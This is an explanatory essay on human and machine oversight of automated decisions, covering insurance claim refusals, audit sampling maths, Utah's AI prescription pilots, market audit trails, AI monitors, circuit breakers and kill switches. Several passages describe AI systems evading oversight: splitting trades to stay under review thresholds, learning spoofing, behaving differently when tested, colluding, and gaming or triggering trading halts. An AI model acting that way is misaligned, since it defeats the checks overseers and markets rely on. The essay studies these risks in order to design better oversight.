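The insurer Cigna kept doctors as approvers in its claims system, PxDx, but removed the time they needed to review each claim. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong described the system for ProPublica in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023). A program compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it. If they did not match, the program passed the claim to a company doctor to refuse, and doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims this way.

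Doctors spent about 100 hours refusing the claims, at 1.2 seconds each. At ten minutes each, the same refusals would have taken 50,000 hours. The program was simple enough for any doctor to understand, so its complexity did not prevent careful review. Patients then received what Stanford Law School describes as a vaguely worded letter, and had to appeal to get a proper review.

Cigna said that the system sped up payment for routine, low-cost care, and that nobody went without treatment because of it, since it reviewed claims only after treatment. Patients whose claims were refused still had to pay the bills, however. Checking whether a code appears on a list hardly needs a doctor, but that is a reason to say openly that a computer refuses the claims.

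Cigna members sued the company in July 2023 in a proposed class action, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed some of the claims but let others proceed. The judge did not accept at that stage that signing a batch of refusals kept the promise, but did not decide whether Cigna had broken the law.

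A European court following the reasoning in the SCHUFA case would probably treat such refusals as automated, because the doctors relied entirely on the program. The American case depended on the wording of insurance plans. If Cigna had promised only that a doctor would "approve" each refusal, the members' case would have been much weaker.

### Who takes the blame

A reviewer who cannot prevent errors can still be useful to an organisation as someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares this role to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The human operator nearest to an accident absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic, and the pilots,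 who had little practice in flying by hand at that altitude, faced a confusing situation. Public accounts concentrated on their mistakes.

In a later case, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but charged the safety operator, who was behind the wheel to monitor the car. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but also that Uber had supervised its operators poorly and had done little to counter their complacency, which is predictable in people who watch a car that nearly always drives itself correctly.

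Blaming a careless clerk for an automated decision draws a parliament's attention away from the program, so the parliament may discipline the clerk and leave the program running. To avoid this, it could ask how many cases the clerk had to approve that day and who set the target.

### How often to ask for authorisation

An organisation that cannot review everything can ask for human approval only above some threshold, such as a certain trade size. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier considers this as a protection against AI systems that trade outside their mandate. A threshold that is too high leaves the system unchecked when it matters most, while one that is too low sends people so many trades that they approve them blindly.

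A supervisor with 480 minutes a day illustrates the tradeoff. Suppose she catches 80% of bad trades when she has ten minutes for each, but only 5% when she has one minute. A high threshold sends her the 48 largest trades, of which six are bad, and she catches about five. A lower threshold sends her 480 trades, of which 20 are bad. She now catches one and puts her name to the other 19. In general:

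bad trades caught = bad trades referred × chance of catching each one

Lowering the threshold raises the first number and, unless the firm hires more people, reduces the second. Ten supervisors with ten minutes per trade would catch 16 of the 20. Hiring could therefore solve this part of the problem if the trades could wait ten minutes, but many cannot. A threshold based on size also misses harm that builds up from small trades. A trading system that gained from avoiding review might learn to split its orders to stay below the threshold.

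The second part of Brunnermeier's dilemma, which money does not solve, is that a supervisor has to understand a trade to authorise it. If nobody can explain why the AI proposed the trade, she approves it blindly, however long she has to review it. "Liability is then reinjected without control being restored", Brunnermeier writes. Elish calls the same problem a crumple zone.

This seems slightly too pessimistic. A supervisor can enforce limits on what a system does even when she cannot follow its reasoning or judge whether its strategy is wise. For example, she can refuse a trade simply because it would put half the fund into one company. But a computer can enforce a fixed limit too, and faster, so the human approver is least needed in most of the cases where this defence applies.

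### When review works

The best evidence for human review comes from a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect, and since 2016 a program has given them a risk score for each report. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff did not know about the fault, but they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they had grounds for their own judgment.

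Evidence from a real office with real errors is more persuasive than a laboratory study, but one well-run hotline cannot show that most offices would do as well. The hotline's staff also had a separate source of information, time to consider it, and a recognised way to disagree, all of which Cigna's doctors lacked.

Complaints can create similar conditions, because the person who objects brings new facts and someone has to read them. When patients in the United States appealed a private Medicare plan's refusal of advance approval in 2023, the plan reversed its decision about 82% of the time, according to the health research organisation KFF. Patients appealed only about 12% of refusals, probably those they had the best grounds to challenge, so the rest may have been wrong less often. The figure still shows that a second review can change a large number of decisions.

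An agency could apply this to ordinary approvals as well. It could have officers record their own judgment before they see the computer's output, and protect the time they have for each case. Spatola recommends testing whether staff can still detect failures after long use of a system, and making sure they can override it in practice. These measures cost money, which removes some of the savings agencies buy such systems for. They are feasible for decisions to refuse benefits or operations, but not for placing trades or filtering posts as people type.

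Premise 2 is correct for those fast decisions. It is also correct for slower ones wherever the organisation will not pay for proper review, but a legislature can forbid that choice. Even good reviewers with enough time can miss faults when they review decisions one by one. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, imagines a city platform that gradually moves investment towards neighbourhoods that already do well, and sends more police to places where earlier patrols recorded more crime. No single decision is clearly wrong, and an official who reviewed each one carefully could approve them all. The fault is in the goals that someone gave the system, and people can see it only by comparing many decisions.

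## Checking by sample, by record and by machine

To find a fault that shows up only across many decisions, like the one in Santoro's imaginary city, someone has to compare decisions in bulk, though not read them all. Accountants have long approved a company's books after checking a small share of its transactions. The third premise of the sceptical argument, however, is that samples, records and machines that monitor other machines do not replace the review of each automated decision.

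### How many cases an auditor has to read

Suppose that a share p of a system's decisions is wrong and an auditor picks n decisions at random. Each pick has a chance of 1 − p of being correct, so the chance that all n are correct, and the auditor finds nothing, is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one error, the auditor has to bring this down to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

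To have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong decision, an auditor needs to check 299 randomly chosen cases if 1% of decisions are wrong, and about 30,000 if 0.01% are wrong. Dividing three by the error rate gives nearly the same answers.

The formula does not include the total number of decisions. A random sample of 299 cases works as well for a hundred million decisions as for a million, so volume is much less of a problem for an auditor than for someone who must approve every decision. At ten minutes each, 299 cases take about 50 hours, a day's work for six or seven people. Reviewing a million decisions in a day would take about 20,800 people. Rarer errors require larger samples, and 30,000 cases would keep about 620 people busy for a day. Auditors often need to find only one wrong decision, because an engineer who learns why the program made it can look for others with the same cause.

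If an auditor reads a sample of 299 cases and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be just under 1%. In a system that makes a million decisions a day, that would be nearly 10,000 wrong decisions daily. A parliament that is told an audit found no errors should therefore ask how many cases the auditor read.

Regular sampling also shortens the correction time. In the earlier example, one decision in a thousand was wrong and the agency took 30 days to detect the fault. Two reviewers who together read 96 random decisions a day would reach their first wrong one after about 11 days on average. That would prevent about 19,000 wrong decisions, assuming the reviewers recognised the error.

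### What a sample misses

Suppose one decision in a million leads to a death. An audit of 30,000 cases has about a 3% chance of including such a decision, and the auditor would need about three million cases for a 95% chance. An auditor can improve the odds by drawing more cases from the decisions where an error would do the most harm, such as denials of surgery, but must know beforehand which decisions those are.

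Samples can also miss errors that come all at once. An auditor who spreads 299 random cases over a year reads fewer than one a day. If the program works perfectly for 364 days and gets every decision wrong on the remaining one, the sample has a 44% chance of missing that day. Daily samples would catch the errors, but only after the fact, which is soon enough for a benefit payment but much too late for a trading program that does its damage in 20 minutes.

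The formula assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they recognise only a share d, the p in the formula becomes p × d. If auditors recognised 46% of errors, as the most experienced radiologists did in the mammography experiment, they would need to review 650 cases instead of 299 at a 1% error rate. If nobody can recognise the error, d is zero and no sample is large enough. A larger sample would not reveal the drift in Santoro's city either. Detecting that drift requires totals, such as the investment in each neighbourhood, which a computer can calculate from every decision.

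So premise 3 is wrong about errors that are fairly common, recognisable and reversible. For these, sampling achieves most of what full review would, with a tiny fraction of the effort.

### Utah's AI prescriptions

Utah regulators are moving one medical AI system in stages from full review to sampling. In a pilot that runs until 5 October 2027, Nolla Health's system prescribes topical acne treatments to adults who have not visited a doctor. Under the plan described in *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026), a doctor approves every prescription in the first stage, which covers 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers 500, the system issues prescriptions without prior approval and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, a doctor checks a sample every week.

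The state's own account, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, describes checks that are stricter in some respects. At first, two doctors approve each prescription. The company can apply to move past this stage only if doctors agree with the system at least 95% of the time and the system has never missed a "hard stop", a rule that excludes certain patients, such as those who are pregnant. Later audits are monthly and cover at least 10% of cases. A severe adverse event returns the system to full human review.

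An error that affects one patient in a hundred has a 37% chance of not appearing in the first stage, but less than a 1% chance of not appearing in a review of 500 patients. If the doctors found no errors among the 500, they could be 95% confident that the true error rate was below about 0.6%. That is low enough for acne cream but would be far too high for chemotherapy. Utah has therefore limited the harm any one error can do by allowing the system to choose only from pre-approved treatments and barring it from prescribing pills or treating severe acne.

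A fixed percentage is a poor way to set the audit's size, because the chance of catching an error depends on the number of cases checked. If the system issued 200 prescriptions in a month, a 10% audit would cover 20. If 1% of the prescriptions were wrong, the audit would have a little under a one in five chance of catching an error. At 100,000 prescriptions, the same rule would make doctors read 10,000, far more than they need. Sampling only issued prescriptions also leaves out anyone the system wrongly turned away.

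An older Utah pilot ran into a different difficulty, because doctors disagree about what counts as an error. The pilot lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions that a doctor has already written. Under Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), doctors would approve renewals for the first 250 patients, review those for the next 1,000 afterwards, and then check 5–10% a month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended. In the remaining cases they asked for more information, and a second doctor usually thought the request unnecessary. When approval by either doctor counted as agreement, the rate was 97%.

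The rate of doubtful renewals was therefore either 9% or 3%, depending on which doctor's judgment is used. With that much disagreement, it makes little sense to claim that such reviews can find errors that occur once in 10,000 cases. Every doctor also relied on what the system had asked the patient, so a symptom it never asked about would stay hidden. The child protection staff in Allegheny County were better placed to notice such omissions because they had heard the caller themselves. The doctors who reviewed the renewals were Doctronic's own, although the state has started an independent review.

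The state has since improved the design by requiring 250 renewals within each group of medicines before it relaxes the checks, rather than 250 in total as first planned. This keeps many easy renewals of common drugs from hiding errors with a rarer one. Utah's medical licensing board, which learned of the pilot only after it had started, had called for its suspension in April 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. That was a fair answer for the first phase, but the board's concern would be harder to dismiss once sampling begins.

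### Records that let someone reconstruct a decision

When a sample turns up a suspicious decision, an investigator has to find out how it was made. For the Australian job seeker, the investigator would need the data the program held about her when the decision was made, the version of the program and its settings, the result, the time, and the name of any official who opened her file. The agency would have to keep the original data even if it later corrected a mistake in it, because the program acted on the mistake. With a language model, the investigator would also need the exact model, its instructions, the documents it looked up and any random numbers that affected its answer. An explanation the model writes afterwards can't replace these records, because it may not match the process that produced the decision.

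A complete record is still of little use if the agency could have altered it or refuses to reveal its program. *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Josh Kroll, Joanna Huey and colleagues, proposes a way around this. Before it decides any cases, the agency publishes a cryptographic commitment to its rule, a string of characters that hides the rule but makes any later change to it detectable. After each decision, the agency supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the committed rule, applied to the person's data, gives the announced result. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the rule or the data, and a court can still order the agency to disclose the rule.

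The proofs establish what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, which means that the agency applied the same rule to everyone and fixed it before knowing whom it would help or hurt. The method can also cover random selection. In a visa lottery, officials would have to commit to the source of random numbers as well as the rule, because otherwise they could rerun the draw until a friend won.

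Such proofs would not have helped the 964 Australians, because the system there seems to have applied its outdated rule quite consistently. A proof can expose favouritism and secret alterations, but somebody still has to judge whether the rule is lawful. The computation required also grows with the size of the program, so the method is easier to apply to a benefits formula than to a large language model.

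### The Consolidated Audit Trail

American markets have the most ambitious working record of fast decisions. In the flash crash of May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US markets regulator, afterwards ordered the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database designed to track all trades in shares and options, according to Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *SEC Takes Action to Curb Skyrocketing Costs of Consolidated Audit Trail*. Investigators can use it to follow an order from one firm to the next.

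Even this record can be too imprecise for fast trading. Under a rule the SEC proposed in November 2026, firms would have to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time. If one firm's clock is 50 milliseconds fast and another's is 50 milliseconds slow, their simultaneous orders will appear a tenth of a second apart. Trading programs can react much faster than that, so timestamps alone may not show which firm moved first.

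The audit trail also lacks some links between orders. Brokers often combine several customers' orders into one, and Learn Laws' *SEC Extends Temporary Exemptive Relief for CAT NMS Plan Requirements* (2026) reports that they have until 31 January 2028 to meet certain requirements to link these combined orders to the originals. Even a perfect trail would show only which orders a program placed and when. To learn why it placed them, investigators would have to go to the firm and its model.

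The larger dispute is about money. InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback* (2025) reports that a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's plan for funding the trail in 2025. The SEC then approved a revised plan and relaxed several requirements to save money. According to RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026), the operators may now delete data more than three years old. The SEC expects this and the other changes to save $50–70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget. But it generally has five years to seek penalties, so some of the data could be deleted before a case begins.

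The November proposal would go much further, as Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) explains. The SEC would take over the trail from the 29 exchanges and associations that now run it, and Congress would fund it. The public can comment until 25 January 2027. The change would make the trail more accountable in Bovens's sense, since Congress could question the SEC directly about how it runs the trail. It would also let a future Congress weaken market supervision by cutting the trail's budget.

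### Machines that monitor machines

A machine can read every record, so a supervisor no longer has to rely on samples. Danielsson and Uthemann argue in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) that AI suits some kinds of supervision much better than others. It should do well at the day-to-day supervision of individual firms, such as catching fraud, because data is plentiful, the rules stay mostly fixed and a mistake does little harm. It is less suited to preventing financial crises, because a typical developed country has a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43, each crisis differs from the last, and supervisors generally learn which data mattered only afterwards.

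Danielsson and Uthemann also expect that a supervisor who tried to watch for every threat would get mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 of a million daily decisions are bad, and that a monitor flags 90% of the bad ones and 1% of the good ones. It would raise about 10,090 alarms a day, of which only 90, or one in 112, would be real. At ten minutes per alarm, 210 people could check them all, about a hundredth of the staff that full review would need, but they would soon learn to dismiss the alarms. If the monitor wrongly flagged only 0.1% of good decisions, 23 people could check the alarms, and one in 12 would be real.

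Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, propose four layers of monitoring. Modules beside each AI model would enforce limits within milliseconds, and others would check compliance across the firm. Regulators would run their own AI agents to search anonymised data from many firms for signs of collusion or instability. Independent auditors would run a fourth set of checks. The proposal's main example is spoofing, in which a trader misleads others by placing orders it intends to cancel. Trading agents might learn to do this without being told to, and the layers are supposed to isolate the behaviour as it happens.

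The design sensibly puts the fastest checks closest to the trades. But firms would host the first two layers. If they also supplied the data for the regulator's agents, the regulator would depend on self-reporting, much as the Australian parliament did. A record like the Consolidated Audit Trail would help, because brokers and exchanges report separately and a regulator can compare their reports.

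Supervisors had started using AI by late 2026, though with more modest aims than modules that step in within milliseconds. *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reports that agencies were using AI to monitor firms' exposures and communications. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets* covers a similar effort at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives. *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a draft speech in which the head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said AI agents could help staff review cases and spot gaps in intelligence, while human specialists would keep the difficult judgments.

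### Who checks the monitor

Suppose a regulator's AI clears a firm that collapses a month later. A parliament will want to know why, and the regulator may be as unable to explain the decision as the Houston school district was. Danielsson and Uthemann ask who is accountable in such a case, and how a firm could challenge a finding that the AI cannot explain in terms a judge understands.

An agency can let an AI point inspectors to suspicious records without letting it decide anything. If the inspectors then accuse a firm of spoofing, their evidence is the orders themselves, which the firm can contest in the ordinary way. The head of the agency still answers for the result. Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that this division of labour can last, because people who come to depend on an AI's advice may have no real alternative to accepting it. They are probably right about predictions of a crisis,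 which nobody can check in advance, but an inspector can check a spoofing alarm by looking up the orders.

This reply deals only with the alarms the monitor raises, but the violations it misses matter more. An agency can test for misses by planting known violations among ordinary records. If the monitor catches all 299 planted violations, the agency can be 95% confident that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of violations of that kind. Inspectors can also read a random sample of the records the monitor did not flag. These checks keep people in charge of the monitor without an endless series of further monitors, but they cover only the kinds of violation that someone thought to plant or can recognise. AI models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, so samples of real decisions are preferable where possible.

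A monitor may also share the blind spots of the system it checks. Danielsson and Uthemann think the authorities will probably rely on the same AI engine as the firms, and might therefore discover a weakness only after a crisis has begun. Giving regulators stronger models than the firms have, as some propose, would not remove a blind spot that both models acquired from the same data. Danielsson and Uthemann want the authorities to run several engines from different vendors, trained on different data, and Kurshan and colleagues also want monitors that vary in design.

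How much it helps to use several monitors depends on how different they are. If two monitors each miss 10% of bad decisions, and their misses are unrelated, only 1% get past both. But if half of each monitor's misses come from a shared blind spot, more than 5% get past both, and adding a third monitor with the same blind spot could not bring the figure below 5%. Monitors that differ enough may be hard to find, because building AI engines favors large companies, and a few of them could end up as the only vendors.

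Some of the variety could come from much simpler programs. A fixed limit on how much a firm may trade in a minute uses no training data, so it cannot pick up blind spots from that data, and a minister can explain it to parliament in a sentence. It will miss anything subtle, but it can block a trade without waiting for someone to read an alarm.

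## Slowing or stopping automated decisions

Fixed limits of this kind would let people decide beforehand when an automated system must stop, so they would not need to keep up with it. The fourth premise of the sceptical argument, however, is that nobody can slow or stop fast systems without unacceptable drawbacks. Financial exchanges have the longest experience of trying to slow or stop such systems.

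### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling because of worries about Greek debt when a crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the summary of a report in which the staffs of the SEC and the CFTC reconstructed the crash.

At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes how this program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Volume was a poor guide to demand, because it also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, such a program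 sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then resell contracts to one another until volume reaches 50,000, it sells 4,500, even though there are no new buyers.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the first contracts. At about 2:41 they started selling too, and the price fell 3% in four minutes. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the total, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell another 1.7%.

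The SEC published a letter in which CME Group, the exchange's owner, describes the half second before trading paused. The price fell 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, on sales of 1,100 contracts. The final six points of the drop took five milliseconds and came from stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers paused the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, even though the fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51.

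Individual shares had no such pause. Many firms that normally offer to buy and sell had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved suspiciously fast. Each firm's precaution was sensible, but together they left some shares with almost no buyers. A few traded for a penny and others for $100,000. By 3:00 most prices were back near their earlier levels, and exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. The market-wide circuit breaker of the time was not triggered because the Dow index fell about 9%, short of the lowest threshold of 10%. After 2:30 p.m., even a 10% fall would not have halted trading.

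The timing suggests that the pause helped the market recover, because the large seller had not finished selling, but it does not prove this, since low prices attract buyers anyway. Five seconds is long enough for trading programs to place new buy orders before more stop orders trigger one another, though far too short for a person to work out why a market is collapsing. CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require similar pauses in every market, especially the many separate venues that trade shares.

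Explaining the crash took much longer. The CFTC and SEC published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) after 12 days. According to dates in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the final findings came 147 days after the crash and an advisory committee's recommendations came 288 days after it. CNNMoney (2010) reported that some on Wall Street were surprised that the findings made no specific policy recommendations. The findings were probably also incomplete, because they did not mention Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London. In 2015 American prosecutors charged him with spoofing the E-mini market on the day of the crash, and he later pleaded guilty to spoofing. People still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

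Regulators acted before they had an explanation. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on 20 May, published as the Senate Banking Committee's *Examining the Causes and Implications of the May 6, 2010, Market Plunge* (2010). The SEC's chairman told senators that day that the agency was already working with exchanges on trading pauses for individual stocks. The first pauses took effect in June, more than three months before the findings. A democratic body can limit the damage from a failure before it fully understands the cause.

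### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of US share trading, had no quick way to stop its own program. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, staff preparing for 1 August 2012 copied new software onto only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, the setting meant to start the new software started an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old program no longer counted the shares it had already traded, so it kept trading when it should have stopped.

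When the market opened, Knight's system had 212 customer orders to fill. In about 45 minutes it made more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Before trading began, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Staff did not act on the emails, which had not been designed as alarms. Once trading went wrong, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which started the old program there as well. If losses built up steadily, cutting Knight off from the market after five minutes would have limited them to about $50 million.

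A circuit breaker based only on prices would have missed much of Knight's erroneous trading, which helped move the price by more than 10% in only 37 of the 154 stocks involved. Limits on the firm itself would have worked better, and US rules already required them. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for its inadequate controls, less than 3% of what the error had cost the firm. Within five months, Knight agreed to be taken over by a competitor.

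### Circuit breakers, limits and kill switches

Exchanges can halt a whole market. In the United States, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops all share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15. Neither halt applies after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the day. These thresholds date from 2013.

Exchanges can also halt a single stock. Suppose a large company's shares have traded at an average of $100 over the past five minutes. Under the American rule, called limit up-limit down, they may trade only between $95 and $105 for most of the day. If the price stays at either limit for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses the stock for five minutes and restarts trading with an auction. Smaller companies generally have wider limits. Futures exchanges use much shorter pauses, which can interrupt a surge as well as a fall. Interactive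 Brokers describes several of these pauses on 9 April 2025, after news of a suspension of American tariffs.

Pre-trade limits apply to a firm's orders before they reach the exchange. An SEC rule adopted in November 2010 requires brokers to reject orders that would exceed a customer's credit limit or that look like mistakes, such as duplicates. EU rules require similar checks, and also require a firm that trades by algorithm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel all its waiting orders. The rules CME Group (2024) published for one of its EU venues provide kill functions for the venue and the clearing house, which guarantees that trades are completed, as well as the trading firm.

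A kill function cancels pending orders but does not reverse completed trades. If Knight had used one after 45 minutes, it would still have owned about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want.

### Deliberate delays and batch auctions

Some exchanges slow every order slightly. IEX, an American exchange, sends orders through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds. The delay lets the exchange update its prices before the fastest traders can take advantage of old ones. It is too short for a person to review a trade, since a blink lasts several hundred times longer.

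Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a larger change in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). They compared the E-mini with a fund that tracks the same index. The two prices move together from minute to minute but not from millisecond to millisecond, and whoever notices a gap first can buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. As firms spent heavily on speed, the typical gap's duration fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to seven in 2011, but the profit from each gap hardly changed.

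Trading firms race each other because exchanges process orders one at a time. Suppose a firm has offered to sell a share at $100, and news arrives that makes the share worth more. The firm rushes to cancel its offer while nine equally fast rivals rush to buy. If chance decides whose message arrives first, the firm cancels in time once in ten tries. It will charge ordinary investors more to cover its losses.

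In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short period, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then fills them together at a single price. A trader who is a tenth of a millisecond faster than its rivals benefits only when news arrives in the last thousandth of the period. Even then, traders who want the same share have to outbid one another. Taiwan's stock exchange ran on repeated auctions for years before it switched to continuous trading in 2020, so the idea is workable.

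Processing orders in batches every tenth of a second would not give a human time to review them, but it could improve other controls, because a firm would lose little by checking an order properly before sending it. When speed decides who wins, every check costs the firm money, so it has a reason to skip some. Batches would also simplify the records. Investigators using the Consolidated Audit Trail may struggle to tell which of two orders came first, but within a batch that wouldn't matter.

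### How halts performed in 2015, 2016 and 2020

On 24 August 2015, US markets opened to heavy selling. The S&P 500 did not fall 7%, which would have halted the whole market, but the rule that pauses single stocks after sharp price moves paused 471 stocks and funds a total of 1,278 times, by the SEC staff's count. Many were exchange-traded funds, which own baskets of shares. Trading firms normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it owns by buying one and selling the other. With so many pauses, they often could not do this, and some funds briefly sold for about a third less than the shares they owned were worth. Exchanges later changed how paused stocks reopen.

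China's experience was much worse. From January 2016, a 5% fall in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the index reached the 7% limit within minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January, the market closed less than half an hour after it opened. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

Traders who fear that a halt will trap them sell before it arrives, and their selling makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov and colleagues used a mathematical model to show that a circuit breaker can lower prices, increase volatility and make its own threshold easier to reach. China's rule encouraged this behaviour because, after the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would stop trading until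 the next day.

The US market-wide breaker, whose first two thresholds are six percentage points apart, stopped trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020 as the pandemic spread. None of these halts was followed by a second halt the same day. A working group of exchanges and other firms reviewed those days and found no significant magnet effect, although exchanges have an interest in defending their own rules. The effect is also hard to measure, because a falling market approaches the threshold anyway and nobody can observe how far it would have fallen without one. On three of the four days the index closed below the level at which trading had halted, and investors had good reasons to sell that a pause could not remove.

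Halts therefore help most when the trading itself is driving prices down, as in 2010. Their design matters a great deal, and regulators learned some of what works only by making mistakes.

### The Bank of England on AI trading agents

In 2026 the Bank of England began to consider whether AI would require new ways to slow or stop automated decisions. Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, had asked in a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, whether AI models could threaten financial stability. Global Trading's summary of the same name reports that Hall imagined "deep trading agents" that might collude undetected or worsen volatility, and warned that heads of trading would be held responsible. In October 2025 Hall told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time, as Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

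Parliament's Treasury Committee thought the Bank of England was being too passive. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected that description in an April letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. The Bank was already testing whether AI agents would all trade the same way at once, known as herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

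In June, Breeden (2026) said in *Agents of change* that having a human approve every action by an agent was unlikely to be realistic. She suggested that the Bank could use its simulations to explore guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown", but she did not propose introducing them. The Bank could also use the simulations to explore whether designers should build public policy goals into the agents' own objectives.

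In November the Financial Policy Committee warned that AI agents could drain deposits or move markets too quickly even when each works as intended, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). If a hundred agents each sold for a sensible reason, a switch for turning off faulty models would not help, because none would be faulty. A halt triggered by prices has an advantage here because it does not depend on finding the cause.

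Hall returned to the subject that month, warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten market liquidity, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) added that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, individually or in groups.

These dangers lie mostly in the future. Business Quarter describes a survey in which 46% of the financial firms that completed it in full used agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. The Bank considers the use of agents in the most important financial functions limited, so it can still decide what kind of switch to require before markets depend on them.

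### Whether AI can game a halt

Brunnermeier accepts that circuit breakers have contained flash crashes, but expects them to work less well against AI agents that predict people better than people can predict them. Such an agent could exploit a halt by selling just before it, which would strengthen the magnet effect, by triggering it to keep a rival from trading, or by taking a position that profits from the auction when trading restarts.

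Triggering a halt on purpose is expensive in a busy stock. To hold a $100 share at $95 for 15 seconds, a program must sell to everyone willing to pay $95 or more, which could take millions of dollars. In a rarely traded stock it might take a few thousand. Deliberate halts are so a more serious threat to small companies' shares than to the market as a whole, unless many agents act together. Exchanges can make triggering a halt riskier by ending the reopening auction at a random time, as some European exchanges do. Brunnermeier also recommends randomised auction times, but as a defence against collusion.

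The argument about kill switches is stronger. Algorithms supply most of the standing offers to buy and sell, so shutting them all off would remove the buyers that everyone else needs. It would also leave funds with half-finished hedges and set off demands for more collateral. Brunnermeier says human traders could not handle the volume, just as cash could not if electronic payments failed. The switch is then an "illusion", because a regulator that knows this will hesitate to use it.

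The extent to which an off switch is an illusion depends on what it turns off. When Knight's systems failed, the firm told customers to send their orders elsewhere, and the market kept running even though Knight had handled a tenth of its trading. An AI model that dozens of firms rely on would be harder to do without. Brunnermeier wants central banks to run a stress test in which a widely used model fails or disappears, to see whether banks could switch to a rival or an older version. A regulator could use the same test to judge whether it could switch the model off without doing too much damage.

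Premise 4 is therefore false for a single firm or program that others can replace, but it may well become true for a technology that a whole market depends on if nobody keeps a substitute ready.

### Separate markets for people and machines

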